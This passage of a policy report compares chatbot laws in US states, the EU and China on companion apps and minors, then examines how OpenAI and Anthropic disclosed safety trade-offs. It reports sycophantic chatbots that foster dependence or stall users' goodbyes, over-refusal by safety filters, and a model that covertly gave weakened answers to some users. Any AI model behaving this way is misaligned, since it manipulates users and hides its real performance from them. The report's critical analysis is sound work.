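- deceiving minors about its mechanical nature
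- any other simulation of companionship that the attorney general identifies by regulation

The remaining four cover the promotion of suicide, self-harm, disordered eating or drug use; encouragement of secrecy or isolation; engagement that overrides safety measures; and sexual content.

The law applies to almost any general assistant, because it covers generative AI that gives "ongoing, adaptive responses" in ordinary language. Exemptions for customer service and research tools apply only if the tool can't discuss anything else. An operator must check that a user isn't a minor before providing any of the features barred for minors. If the student who talks to ChatGPT every evening lived in Buffalo and declined an age check, she would get the restricted version even though she is 20.

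New York's rule on flattery is stricter than California's. California requires reasonable measures against excessive flattery, while New York bans flattery and sycophancy outright without defining either. A chatbot that tells a 12-year-old "Great work!" after a maths problem might break the New York rule. Justine Gluck, a policy analyst at the Future of Privacy Forum, told the Associated Press that several of the categories are broadly worded or undefined, and asked "where ordinary conversational responsiveness ends and prohibited behavior begins".

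Current models may not be able to comply fully even where a rule's meaning is clear. The best model tested by Huang and colleagues broke a similar design code in about one in seven checks, although the prompts were deliberately difficult. In New York, a single lapse seems to be enough for a violation. Under California's "reasonable measures" standard, an operator that tested carefully and still missed something could still comply.

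New York's limit on memory is unusually precise. If a 15-year-old talks about her parents' divorce one evening, the chatbot can't bring it up the next morning, although it can remember which equations she found difficult. California leaves a similar decision to parents. The trial by Kirk and colleagues suggests that New York's limits on relationships and emotional appeals will have more effect than its limit on memory. But the trial's participants were adults, while both states' memory rules cover minors.

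The bill adds no notice but leaves New York's 2025 law in force, so minors there will still get the three-hour reminder when the new limits begin. California could have avoided its gap by leaving the old notices in place until July.

### Washington, Colorado and Congress

Washington chose more frequent notices for minors, while Colorado focused on how the chatbot behaves. On a natural reading, Colorado's duty to take reasonable measures against simulated emotional dependence covers a chatbot that writes "I'd be lost without you" to a minor. It doesn't clearly cover a chatbot that a teenager can't stop using if the chatbot never claims to need anyone.

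The rules the state's attorney general proposed in August 2026 would partly make up for this, because they encourage testing and monitoring records that could reveal users' dependence as well as the chatbot's affectionate language. Eichen and Leong note that the draft would accept largely the same methods of estimating age as California does. That could save operators from building a separate age check for each state.

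No federal law has replaced these state rules. The Associated Press reported in late October 2026 that Congress was doing little to regulate AI, even as President Trump warned states against regulating it themselves. As introduced, the GUARD Act would require half-hourly notices and ban AI companions for minors. A second Senate bill, the CHAT Act of September 2025, would require hourly notices and parental consent before a minor could use a companion. As introduced, neither bill would require providers to tell adults which features encourage attachment.

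### Do any of these laws make providers explain emotional design?

Adults get almost no disclosures of this kind. Neither California nor New York requires OpenAI to tell the 20-year-old student whether memory or agreeable replies make people more attached to a chatbot, or what the company has learned about users like her.

Children in California could be told a little more from July 2027. Adam's Law requires "usage reminders" and "disclosures" that a child is likely to notice and understand, and it ties other protective features to the risks the operator has identified. An operator could use these disclosures to explain that the chatbot's friendliness is a design choice and that some children find it hard to stop using it. But the act specifies little about what the disclosures must contain beyond the identity notice and a warning that a linked parent may receive alerts. The June draft also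 called for "risk prompts" suited to a child's age, but the enacted text omits them.

Parents have the strongest claim to an explanation because the act lets them decide whether to turn on memory, allow notifications and extend the time limits. Operators must promote these controls with reminders and tutorials, and test every two years whether families can find and use them. A father will probably learn how to turn on memory for his 15-year-old son, but the operator doesn't have to tell him whether children with memory turned on spend more time chatting or find it harder to stop.

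The public safety policy comes closest to a design disclosure, because operators must describe in it how they limit flattery and emotional reliance. But they only have to describe their precautions, not identify the features that create attachment or report their effects.

Restricting a feature for children reduces the need to explain it to them. For example, if a chatbot doesn't flatter children, they don't need a notice about flattery. Adults still have the same features, and legislators have mostly left them to work out the effects for themselves.

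State attorneys general have asked for more. In a December 2025 letter, reproduced in the committee analysis of the June draft, 42 of them asked 13 companies, including OpenAI, Google and Character.AI's owner, to keep a warning about harmful outputs permanently visible on the screen where people type. They also asked the companies to report publicly where their models might be sycophantic, publish safety test results before release and notify users who had been exposed to harmful flattery. The companies don't have to meet these requests unless a law requires it.

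According to BillTrack50, New York bill A9317 would require chatbots that mimic human relationships to show both adults and children a visible warning about their emotional and psychological risks, in every language the chatbot uses. The warning would be the same on every such product, so users wouldn't learn what a particular provider knows about its own features. The bill's last recorded action was its referral to a committee in January 2026.

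## How have the European Union and China drafted their rules?

The European Union's identity notice resembles California's more than New York's. Under Article 50 of the AI Act, which has applied to chatbots since 2 August 2026, providers must design any system that interacts directly with people so that users know they are dealing with an AI by the first interaction at the latest. The duty falls on whoever offers the system under their own name, so a start-up that rents a model and sells it as a virtual friend must give the notice itself.

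A provider can omit the notice if, given the context, it would be obvious to someone "reasonably well-informed, observant and circumspect" that they are dealing with an AI. EU courts have long used a similar hypothetical consumer to decide whether advertising misleads. Many people using an app late at night are less alert than this consumer. The provider of an app called "My AI Girlfriend" could also argue in Europe, as in California, that the name makes a notice unnecessary. Under the act's preamble, providers should allow for age and disability if they also intend the system for people who are vulnerable for those reasons, but that does little for a 12-year-old on an app made for adults. The Commission began consulting on guidelines for Article 50 in September 2025. Guidelines can clarify what counts as obvious, but they can't add New York's requirement to repeat the notice.

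Another part of Article 50 comes closer to requiring companies to disclose how a product is designed. A company that uses an emotion recognition system must tell the people exposed to it that the system is in use. Because the act defines these systems by their use of biometric data, the duty could cover an AI companion that infers sadness from a user's voice, but not one that infers it from typed messages.

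Since February 2025, Article 5 of the EU AI Act has banned AI systems that use subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques to materially distort people's behavior, if this causes or is reasonably likely to cause significant harm. It also bans systems that exploit vulnerabilities due to age, disability or a person's social or economic situation, subject to a similar harm test.

That test makes Article 5 hard to use against companion apps. In the experiment by De Freitas and colleagues, the most effective reply to a goodbye kept people in the chat for about a minute and a half. A regulator would struggle to call that significant harm, even if it happened every night for a year. *Risks and Rights in Artificial Companionship* (2026), by the European consumer organisation BEUC, calls the act's safeguards "feeble". Negreiro and Anaç (2026), writing for the European Parliament's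 research service in May, found that the EU had no legal framework specific to AI companions.

### Features "likely to create emotional dependencies"

The European Commission proposed such rules for children on 17 September 2026, in the EU KIDS Act. For social networks and video platforms, the main measure is an age limit that would stop children under 15 from opening accounts on their own, according to the Commission's *Proposal for EU KIDS Act*. For chatbots, the Commission focused on how companies design them. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible for technology, said chatbots could no longer act as "human friends" to minors, according to Euractiv's *L'EU Kids Act vise les chatbots IA trop amicaux*.

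Parents may not know enough to manage the risk themselves. *What Teenagers' AI Use Reveals About the EU Kids Act* (Galissaire, 2026) describes a YouGov survey of 970 French children and 1,138 parents, in which 40% of 11- and 12-year-olds said they used general-purpose generative AI at least weekly. According to parents, 26% did. Of the children that age who used generative AI, 14% said they confided in it.

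Article 14 contains the chatbot rules. It could apply to ChatGPT as well as Character.AI, because it covers both AI companions and "general conversational chatbots" that minors can access. According to Roeingh (2026), in *Europe Wants to Regulate AI Friends. But How Do You Curb Dependency?*, providers would have to:

- avoid features and behaviors that simulate personal relationships in ways "likely to create emotional dependencies"
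- by default, not reuse information from a minor's earlier conversations, unless safety requires it
- assess the risks before release and monitor them afterwards, although micro and small companies would be exempt from the monitoring
- avoid automatically activating or prominently displaying a chatbot inside a social network, video platform or game, and make it easy to opt out

A provider could do all of this without telling a child or her parents which features it had found risky. The proposal is also more permissive in one respect than New York's S9051B, which bars a chatbot from suggesting to minors that it has emotions, whatever the effect. Under Article 14, a chatbot could apparently tell a child "I enjoyed our chat" if this was unlikely to make her dependent.

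The difference between attachment and dependence therefore matters a great deal, and Roeingh criticises the proposal for leaving it unclear. A child may return to the same companion chatbot, confide in it and find comfort there without obvious harm. He places the grey area where the chatbot acts upset when the child leaves, presents itself as irreplaceable or draws the child away from other people. He adds that the same design may affect a 10-year-old and a 17-year-old differently.

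The word "likely" is also ambiguous. Suppose 100,000 children use an affectionate companion and 1% of them come to depend on it. The design is unlikely to make any particular child dependent, but 1,000 children still become dependent. A provider could therefore call the feature safe because the risk to each child is low, while a regulator could call it unlawful because of the total. Legislators could settle this by stating whether the test concerns an average child, a vulnerable child or the whole group of users.

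Providers would also struggle to test for dependence before release. A trial like the one by Kirk and colleagues takes weeks, and few parents would volunteer their children for it. Companies would probably count suspect replies instead, as Huang and colleagues do. As with California's risk assessments, only later monitoring could show which children become dependent. The exemption for small companies could therefore leave cases undetected if many specialist companion apps qualify for it.

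Roeingh also objects that Article 14 doesn't expressly cover training, which can itself make a chatbot more agreeable. This gap may be smaller than it looks, because the duty extends to "system behaviors". If a model learned to flatter from user ratings, and the flattery helped to simulate a relationship likely to create dependence, the provider would still have to address the flattery, though it wouldn't have to explain where it came from.

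### The difficulty over memory

Memory can make an AI companion feel more like a friend. The Commission's reasons for restricting it with minors are that persistent memory lets a system accumulate sensitive information and can reinforce harmful patterns.

But a chatbot that keeps no memory of earlier conversations can also miss danger. Suppose a 14-year-old tells a chatbot on Tuesday night that she has been thinking about suicide. On Wednesday she asks for help with a farewell letter to a friend. If the chatbot has a record of Tuesday's conversation, it has reason to stop and ask how she is. Otherwise, it may respond as if the friend is moving away and suggest a few warm opening lines.

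Article 14's safety exception covers this case, since the provider could keep Tuesday's disclosure. Deciding what else to keep is harder. A child might mention on Monday that she isn't sleeping, on Thursday that she has given away her guitar, and on Sunday that nobody would notice if she left. No single remark clearly justifies an exception, and the pattern appears only if the system has stored all three. Providers that read the exception narrowly will lose such patterns, but those that read it broadly could store almost everything a child tells them and justify it as a safety measure.

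A provider could limit the problem by separating the two uses of memory. A safety system could check earlier conversations for signs of danger, but the chatbot would not be allowed to mention them to seem closer to the child. The safety system might pass on only an instruction to respond carefully and offer help. This would reduce the effect on attachment but not on privacy, because the company would still hold records of a child's most distressing conversations. The separation would also be hard to apply to a question such as "How are you feeling after last night?", which may be both the safest and the most intimate thing a chatbot can write.

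In the trial by Kirk and colleagues, memory mostly had no effect on adults' attachment, so privacy is probably the better argument for the restriction.

New York sets a time limit and California leaves the choice to parents, whereas the Commission's proposal would leave much to the provider's judgment of what safety requires. That could produce better decisions than a fixed time limit, but parents could not easily check them.

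### Off switches and manipulative interfaces

The Digital Fairness Act, which the Commission proposed on 11 November 2026, would also protect adults. It would replace the EU's main directive on unfair commercial practices with a regulation and add nearly 20 specific obligations, according to the EU Internet Law & Policy Blog's *The Digital Fairness Act* (2026). The European Parliament and the member states have not yet taken positions on it.

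Article 10 would forbid companies from running online interfaces "in a manner that is likely to deceive or manipulate consumers". The EU's Digital Services Act contains a similar ban, but only for online platforms. The new ban would apply to every business with an online interface, so a companion app that only hosts private chats could not avoid it by arguing that it isn't a platform. A blacklist would contain designs that are always unfair, and the Commission could add to it without new legislation.

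A less prominent clause may matter more for chatbots. *Assessing the EU Digital Fairness Act and Its Promise of Consumer Protection* (Sibony, Esposito and colleagues, 2026) points out that the draft counts continuing to use a service as a "transactional decision". Consumer law protects the decisions people make as customers. If only purchases counted, a chatbot that made a free user feel guilty about leaving would not have distorted any such decision. Under the draft, a regulator could object to a reply that pressured the user into staying another ten minutes.

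The draft also describes vulnerable consumers more broadly than current law. It includes people whose judgment is impaired by a grave "misfortune or circumstance", which could cover a widower who starts talking to an AI companion a month after his wife's death. Current law refers to infirmity, age and credulity, and he might not fit any of those.

It is less clear whether a generated reply is part of an "interface". A leave button hidden in a menu certainly is. A sentence such as "You're leaving already?" appears on the same screen, but a model generated it and may never generate it again. The company could argue that it designed the chat window and not the sentence. This seems weak if the company tested the chatbot and knew how often it wrote such things, which gives regulators another reason to want test records. Sibony and colleagues leave for later analysis whether the proposal protects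 consumers well enough where AI agents are involved.

For addictive features, the Commission mostly gives people the off switches that Domínguez de Olazábal criticises, rather than explanations. Off switches suit login streaks and notifications, which a company can remove without changing the rest of the product, but they suit flattery less well. Most people in the research by Ibrahim and colleagues chose sycophantic replies, so few might turn flattery off, at least if nothing beside the switch explained how it affects their relationships.

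Some of the proposal's clearest duties to inform people concern money. Influencers would have to label advertisements, and apps that sell items for virtual currency would have to show the real price. If a companion asked for a rose costing 500 "hearts", the user would see that it cost €4.99. An adult user would not learn whether the company had designed the companion to ask for gifts when users seemed lonely. For minors, the app would have to turn virtual currency off until a parent approved it.

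The Commission could fine companies up to 6% of worldwide turnover for certain infringements across the EU. The rules would apply 12 months after the regulation enters into force. The EU Internet Law & Policy Blog describes this period as short for a law that requires so many companies to redesign their interfaces.

### China's rules on dependence

China already has binding rules on emotional dependence in adults. Five government bodies, led by the Cyberspace Administration of China, issued interim measures on human-like AI interaction services on 10 April 2026, and these took effect on 15 July. The law firm City-Yuwa translated the full text into Japanese as *人工知能擬人化インタラクティブサービス管理暫定弁法* (2026).

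China's measures apply to services that imitate a person's character, thinking and way of communicating in order to provide continuing emotional interaction. The first draft, which the Cyberspace Administration of China published in December 2025 (国家互联网信息办公室, 2025), covered "emotional interaction" without requiring it to continue. The final text also exempts customer service, question answering, and work and study tools, but only if they don't involve continuing emotional interaction. An assistant that helps a student with coursework would be outside the rules, but its provider could be covered if the assistant also comforted her every evening.

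Large companies may have preferred not to test that boundary. Xinhua's *China introduces rules to rein in AI companion bots* (2026) reports that the major platforms Doubao, Qwen and Yuanbao had recently suspended their AI agent features. The state news agency doesn't give their reasons, but the timing suggests that the measures played a part.

Article 18 requires three kinds of notice. Providers must tell all users that they are interacting with an AI, not a person. If a provider finds signs of excessive dependence or addiction, it must remind the user that an AI generates the content, using a pop-up or something equally noticeable. Providers must also remind users to watch the time after every two hours of continuous use.

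The law firm Latham & Watkins' *China Introduces Rules for AI Companion and Emotional Interaction Services* (2026) lists the two-hour reminder among the duties owed to users who show signs of dependence. City-Yuwa's translation puts the reminder in a separate sentence that covers all continuous use, and Xinhua also describes it separately. The broader reading is more likely. Under the narrower reading, a company that never looked for dependence would rarely have to remind anyone.

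The dependence notice is the more unusual idea because it appears when a user's behavior suggests a problem, whereas New York's reminder depends only on elapsed time. But the Chinese notice repeats a fact that a dependent user probably already knows. The measures don't require the pop-up to mention that she has talked to the companion for 30 evenings in a row, or that other people with the same habit found it hard to stop. To trigger the pop-up, the provider must also analyse her conversations or habits for signs of dependence, which increases surveillance.

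### Limits on designing for dependence

The Chinese measures also restrict the product itself. Providers may not make it a goal of the service to replace social contact, control users' psychology or induce dependence. A company will rarely write such a goal down, and one that rewards engineers for longer sessions could say it only wants satisfied customers. A separate ban, which applies regardless of the provider's goals, covers pandering to users so much that it induces dependence and damages their real relationships. As the ban is worded, a regulator may have to prove both effects, and damage to relationships would be especially hard to prove from chat records.

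Article 19 is much easier to enforce. When a user asks to leave by closing a window, speaking or typing a keyword, the provider must stop promptly and may not continue the conversation to keep the user there. An investigator could test this by typing the keyword and recording the reply. The article seems to rule out most of the tactics that De Freitas and colleagues found in companion apps. The main doubt is whether an ordinary "goodnight" counts as a request to leave or a company can insist on a particular command.

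Providers must also give notice before they close a service or, if they can't, announce the closure promptly. This rule apparently wouldn't require a Chinese company to warn anyone if it rewrote a companion overnight, so Lange's duty of candour would go further.

Minors get stricter protection. Providers may not offer them virtual relatives, partners or other intimate relationships, and need a guardian's consent to offer other human-like services to children under 14. A special mode for minors must include reminders of reality and time limits, and let parents receive safety alerts and see an overview of use. Xinhua cites a 2025 survey of more than 8,500 minors in which over 20% said they wanted to chat only with AI, not with real people.

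The measures handle memory differently from the KIDS Act. They don't stop a companion from remembering a child, but they let users copy and delete their chat history, and they generally require separate consent before a provider trains models on sensitive personal information from conversations. If a child shows clear signs of suicidal intent, the provider must intervene and promptly contact her guardian or emergency contact. This requirement could save the 14-year-old on Tuesday night, before the chatbot needs to remember what she said. It could also stop a child from confiding in the chatbot at all, particularly if she wants to talk about her parents.

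Regulators receive the most detailed information. A provider must file a safety assessment with the provincial internet regulator when it launches or significantly changes a service, and when it reaches a million registered users or 100,000 monthly users. The assessment must cover how long people use the service, their ages, and how the provider detects and handles crises. It does not have to state how many users have become dependent, and the provider does not have to publish it. The same measures ban content that violates "socialist core values", so the regulator that receives this information about users also controls what their AI companions may discuss.

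Chinese scholars have criticised the drafting as well. 董 and 汪 (2026), in *人工智能拟人化互动服务的精准监管及其实现*, argue that the measures need better definitions and should separate the duties of direct and indirect providers. They also want a person's mental state to count in deciding who is vulnerable, since the measures mainly single out minors and older people. That would cover more at-risk adults, but companies would have to make even more sensitive judgments about their users.

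The fines in the measures are small. Where no other law sets a penalty, the maximum is 100,000 yuan for serious cases and 200,000 yuan, or about $30,000, if someone's life or health is harmed. An order to stop registering users or close the service would hurt a large company far more.

### One companion under four sets of rules

Suppose a company sells an app called Wren and describes it in the app store as "your AI best friend". Wren remembers past conversations, sends a message every evening and answers "goodnight" with "Wait, I have to tell you something first." Karim, who is 34, and Ada, who is 15, both talk to it from eight until half past ten.

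| Question | New York's 2025 notice law | EU law in force | EU proposals | China's measures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Must Wren tell Karim that it is an AI? | Yes, at the start | Perhaps not, because the description makes it obvious | Article 50 would still apply | Yes |
| Does he get a reminder that evening? | No, because the next one is due after three hours | No | No fixed interval in the rules described above | Yes, after two hours |
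| Can Wren delay his goodnight? | Yes | Probably, unless significant harm is likely | Possibly not, if the reply counts as a manipulative interface | No, if "goodnight" counts as asking to leave |
| Can Wren recall Ada's earlier chats? | Yes | No specific ban for companions | Not by default, except for safety | Yes, but she can delete them |
| Can Wren be Ada's best friend? | Yes | No specific ban for companions | Not in ways likely to create dependence | Unclear, since the ban names relatives and partners but not friends |
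| Must the company study the effects on users? | No | No specific duty for companions | Yes, for minors | Partly, in a report to the regulator |

New York's notice gives Karim only information that was already in Wren's advertising. From January 2027, S9051B will protect Ada far more than a notice could, but it won't affect Karim. China's measures would give him a reminder and probably an easier exit. The European proposals might also give him an easier exit, along with a switch for the evening message if it counts as an addictive feature.

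Suppose the company had found that its evening messages mostly bring back people who are trying to quit. Karim would want to know that before deciding whether to leave the messages on, but none of these rules clearly requires the company to tell him.

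## What would it mean to disclose a safety trade-off?

Suppose Wren's maker did tell Karim that Wren's evening messages mostly bring back people who are trying to quit. He still wouldn't know why the company kept sending them. Perhaps it had considered messaging only people who asked for messages, but expected to lose a tenth of its subscribers. That would be a safety trade-off, because the safer option would have cost the company revenue. To disclose a trade-off usefully, a provider has to state the options it considered, the measure it used to compare them, the choice it made and who is worse off as a result.

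Providers can easily leave out which users a trade-off harms, because an average doesn't show them. If a change pleases 99 users and harms one, the provider can truthfully report that satisfaction went up. The table lists what a disclosure would need to include for four decisions that every large chatbot provider has to make.

| Decision | Options | Useful measure | Who may bear the cost |
|---|---|---|---|
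| How often to refuse | A stricter or looser filter | Dangerous requests missed and harmless ones refused | People with legitimate questions, or victims of misuse |
| How long to test before release | Release now, test for longer, or start with a few volunteers | Problems that remain untested or unsolved | Early users, or people waiting for a better model |
| When to hand a request to a different model | Never, only in emergencies, or whenever a subject is sensitive | Share of messages switched, and whether the replies improve | People who wanted the model they chose, or people in crisis |
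| Whether to keep a feature that users like but that harms some | Keep it, change it, make it optional or remove it | Benefit to most users and harm to those worst affected | Vulnerable users, or everyone who loses the feature |

### Refusing harmless requests

A filter that stops dangerous requests also stops some harmless ones, and because dangerous requests are rare, it can block far more harmless requests than dangerous ones. Suppose 100 in every million requests are dangerous. A loose filter stops 90 of them and wrongly blocks 0.5% of the harmless requests, or about 5,000. A strict filter stops 99 but wrongly blocks 4%, or about 40,000. The strict filter therefore blocks nearly 3,900 more harmless requests for each additional dangerous one it stops. That may be worthwhile if the dangerous requests concern biological weapons, but users can't judge it without knowing what share of dangerous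 requests each filter misses and what share of harmless ones it blocks.

Anthropic faced this decision when it launched Claude Fable 5 on 9 June 2026. Separate AI systems called classifiers check requests to the model. If they detect a request about cybersecurity, biology or chemistry, or an attempt to copy the model's abilities, an older and weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8, answers instead. In its launch announcement, Anthropic reported that this happened in fewer than 5% of sessions and that some of the redirected requests were harmless. It said it had accepted "overly broad safeguards" to release the model sooner. It also made clear that users asking about biology and chemistry would lose the most, because the older model would handle most of those requests.

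The announcement covers the options, the choice and the downside quite well, but its measure is weaker. The 5% figure is the share of sessions in which the classifiers intervened, and it doesn't show how often they intervened wrongly.

Anthropic brought Fable 5 back on 1 July, after a US export order forced it offline, and added a classifier to deal with a newly reported weakness. In *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the company reported that the classifier worked against that weakness more than 99% of the time. It admitted that the classifier would also flag harmless coding requests more often, but didn't say how often. A programmer deciding whether to pay for Fable 5 would probably care more about how often harmless requests are flagged than about the success rate.

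### Releasing a model despite doubts

The flattering GPT-4o update of April 2025 is a well-documented case of a release decision that went wrong. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the automated tests looked good and the small group of users who tried the update seemed to like it, but some expert testers thought the model's behavior "felt" slightly off. OpenAI had discussed the risk of sycophancy for some time but had no pre-release test for it. The company had to weigh the testers' impressions against the positive results, and it released the update.

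The rollout began on 24 April and finished the next day. By Sunday, 27 April, OpenAI could see that something was wrong. It changed the model's standing instructions that night and began restoring the previous version on Monday. It published a short statement first, then the full account on 2 May.

That account describes the options, the evidence on each side and the choice. It omits how strongly users preferred the update and how many testers had doubts, so outsiders can't tell how close the decision was. The account also reached users a week after they needed it. OpenAI hadn't announced the update in advance because it expected the effect to be subtle. OpenAI could at least have told people that some testers were uneasy and that it had no test for sycophancy.

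ChatGPT had about 500 million weekly users at the time, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. The flattery probably just annoyed most of them. But the update also validated people's doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions, which would have been much more harmful to someone already in a bad state. OpenAI promised to treat such behavior as a reason to block future launches, and to explain known limitations even when an update is small.

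Anthropic released Fable 5 knowing that some of the model's responses to discussions of suicide and self-harm had become worse, according to its *System Card* (2026). Anthropic says that it largely dealt with this by changing the standing instructions in its own Claude app, and that it is working on a training fix for later models. A start-up that builds a virtual friend on Fable 5 writes its own instructions, so its users don't automatically get that change. The disclosure helps them only if the start-up reads it and knows what to add.

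### Switching models in mid-conversation

On 2 September 2025, OpenAI announced in *Building more helpful ChatGPT experiences for everyone* that it would soon send some sensitive conversations, such as those with signs of acute distress, to a model that reasons for longer before it replies. It would do this whichever model the user had chosen because, it said, these reasoning models had followed safety guidelines more consistently in tests.

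TechRadar's *OpenAI responds to furious ChatGPT subscribers* reports that by the end of the month, subscribers were complaining about "silent overrides" and "secret safety routers". Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, replied that the system switched models one message at a time, that it covered "sensitive and emotional topics", and that ChatGPT would name the active model if asked (quoted in Willison, 2025). The Decoder pointed out that this category was broader than the acute distress OpenAI had first described.

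OpenAI had therefore disclosed its plan in advance on its blog, but a user would learn about a particular switch only if she asked. Suppose the student who talks to ChatGPT every evening wants help with a speech for her grandmother's funeral. She is sad but not in danger, and she might get a more guarded reply without knowing why. Neither the announcement nor Turley's statement included the share of messages that the system would switch, or the share of switched messages that came from people in distress.

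OpenAI later reported in *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* that work with more than 170 mental health experts had led to 65% to 80% fewer replies that fell short of its standards. Those gains came from changes to ChatGPT's default model, so they don't show how much the switching helped.

A reasonable argument against announcing each switch is that someone who has just written that she can't cope might take "We have moved you to a safer model" as a rejection and confide less next time. A small label showing the model's name beside every reply would avoid this, because it would look the same whatever she was writing about.

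Anthropic made a more secretive choice with Fable 5. Users saw a notice whenever the older model answered a question about cybersecurity or biology. But if someone asked for help developing the most advanced AI models, Fable 5 would still answer, but deliberately less well and without telling the user. *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5* (Goldman, 2026) reports that Anthropic disclosed this in a paragraph of the 319-page system card. Anthropic said it was concerned that Claude might speed up AI development at companies with weaker safeguards.

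According to the estimate in the original wording, which Willison quotes in *If Claude Fable stops helping you, you'll never know* (2026), the limits would affect about 0.03% of traffic, concentrated in fewer than 0.1% of organisations. If those organisations used Fable 5 as much as the average customer, they would produce less than 0.1% of the traffic, and roughly 30% or more of their requests would get a weakened answer. They probably use it more than average, which would lower that share, but it would still be well above 0.03%.

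Critics of Anthropic objected, and so did safety researchers who usually side with it. Dean Ball, a former White House adviser, said this "secret sabotage" strengthened the argument that AI companies use safety to justify monopolistic behavior. Within two days of the launch, Anthropic apologized for making "the wrong tradeoff" and promised that these requests would visibly go to Opus 4.8 as well.

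Willison's *Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have 'Sabotaged' AI Researchers Using Claude* (2026) quotes Anthropic's explanation that people can probe a visible safeguard, so it has to be robust, which takes time. An invisible one, Anthropic said, can be narrower, catches fewer harmless requests and is quicker to ship. Anthropic gave the options, the measure and the reason for its choice in a few sentences, which it could have published on launch day.

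Ball's complaint was about motive. A hidden limit makes motive hard to judge, since weakening answers to rival developers would also have helped Anthropic commercially. Lange argues that a company that changes a system in the name of safety must actually be acting for that reason. He wants companies to preserve their reasons so that users and regulators can review them later. The system card shows why this matters, because Anthropic logged the change there on 11 June but replaced the description of the original safeguard, so readers have to look elsewhere for the old wording.

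### Keeping what people like

In August 2025, OpenAI replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5 in ChatGPT without a transition period, and many users wanted the old model back. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, soon agreed to restore it for paying subscribers. According to Willison (2025), he added that the company would "watch usage to determine how long to support it".

OpenAI had evidence that GPT-4o was worse than GPT-5 for some people. It acknowledged that GPT-4o had sometimes failed to recognise signs of delusion or emotional dependency. *Helping people when they need it most* (26 August 2025) reported that GPT-5 gave over 25% fewer poor responses than GPT-4o in mental health emergencies.

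Usage is a reasonable measure of how much people like a model but a bad measure of harm, because people who are becoming dependent on GPT-4o use it more. It would have been useful for OpenAI to state, next to the menu where subscribers choose a model, that many people prefer GPT-4o's manner and that it does worse than GPT-5 when a user is in crisis. Removing the model also hurt people who had grown attached to it. OpenAI restored it only for subscribers, so only people who could pay were spared that loss, and they remained exposed to its weaker safeguards.

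In the same August statement, OpenAI disclosed that ChatGPT's safeguards can become less reliable in long conversations. The model might respond properly when someone first mentions suicide but fail to do so after many more messages. This limitation also involves a trade-off. Ending or restarting long conversations might have prevented some failures, but it would also have interrupted students writing essays and lonely people having a bad night. OpenAI kept long conversations open, showed reminders to take a break, and worked on making the safeguards last.

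OpenAI didn't present this as a choice. It gave no failure rate and didn't say how long a conversation has to be before the safeguards weaken. It also made the disclosure on its blog, which a user in a long conversation about suicide is unlikely to be reading.

OpenAI's 2026 follow-up was a better disclosure because it covered usefulness as well as safety. The company reported that giving the model short summaries of earlier warning signs had improved safe responses by 39% in suicide and self-harm cases. It also tested whether the summaries made ordinary conversations worse, and found that users had no meaningful preference either way. However, storing such summaries raises the same privacy problem as memory does for children under the EU's proposal.

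### Dropping a promise to pause

Some trade-offs affect people who have never used the product. Since 2023, Anthropic has had a voluntary policy on catastrophic risks, such as a model helping someone make biological weapons. It had committed not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm unless its safeguards kept the risks acceptable, which implied that it would otherwise pause. It dropped that commitment on 24 February 2026.

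Anthropic (2026) published its reasons the same day. It said that tests often couldn't settle whether a model had crossed a danger threshold, that governments had moved slowly, and that one company might be unable to achieve some of the planned safeguards alone. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) adds that if one developer paused while others carried on, those with the weakest protections would set the pace, though it acknowledges that this situation had not yet arisen. The company still commits to delaying a highly capable model if it has a clear lead over competitors, or if they all have strong safeguards that it can't yet match.

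In *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, Williams and Freund of the research organisation GovAI set out three options. Anthropic could keep the promise and pause, which would mean falling behind. It could keep the promise but rely on an escape clause in a footnote, which allowed weaker safeguards if competitors didn't have equivalent ones. Or it could drop the promise and explain why. They prefer the last option, although they think it makes Anthropic more likely to deploy a model with unacceptable risks. They note that many people had taken the promise as binding, and that Anthropic failed to correct them.

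In place of the promise, Anthropic publishes a risk report every three to six months, in which it has to explain whether it believes the benefits of its models justify their risks, and why. That is close to a regular trade-off disclosure, but Anthropic still sets its own goals and judges its own progress. Readers also can't check the central claim, which is a prediction that a pause would leave less careful companies in the lead. Since the risk falls on everyone, no individual can use the disclosure to opt out, so it can help only if governments, researchers or competitors respond to it.

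### What laws on frontier models require

Three sets of rules require developers of the most advanced models to document some of these decisions. California's SB 53 has applied since January 2026, and its main duties fall on developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. New York's RAISE Act, which legislators amended in 2026 to follow California's law more closely, takes effect on 1 January 2027. The safety and security chapter of the EU's code of practice covers models with systemic risk and binds only the companies that sign it.

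| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | EU code, safety chapter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Published | A safety framework, and a report with each new frontier model that summarises catastrophic risk assessments | A safety framework and similar reports | Summaries of the framework and model reports, if needed to assess or reduce systemic risk |
| Sent to authorities | Regular summaries of risks from the developer's internal use of models; critical incidents, normally within 15 days | Safety incidents, within 72 hours | The full framework, a report on each model with the reasons for releasing it, and serious incidents |
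| Reasons for changes | A public justification within 30 days of a material change to the framework | Much as in California | A log of how and why the framework changed, for the EU's AI Office |
| Permitted redactions | Trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety, national security and legal duties | Much as in California | Details that would weaken safeguards or expose sensitive commercial information |

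SB 53 handles redactions sensibly. A developer that redacts information must describe the kind of information and its reason for removing it, as far as it can without defeating the redaction's purpose, and must keep the full version for five years. Trade-off disclosures also need the law's requirement to justify changes, because it makes a company that weakens a safeguard give its reason publicly.

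But the California law focuses on catastrophic risks, which it defines as those that could contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident involving dangers such as weapons, cyberattacks or a model that escapes its developer's control. If a flattering chatbot contributed to 60 separate suicides over a year, they probably wouldn't qualify, because they wouldn't be a single incident and flattery isn't among the listed dangers. OpenAI's decisions to release the GPT-4o update, switch models in emotional conversations and restore GPT-4o would fall outside that focus.

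SB 53 may not have required Anthropic to justify even its February decision to drop its promise, though the company explained the change thoroughly. The law requires a justification when a developer changes the framework it publishes under SB 53. Anthropic's promise was in its Responsible Scaling Policy, which it describes as voluntary, and it meets its legal duties through a separate document, the Frontier Compliance Framework.

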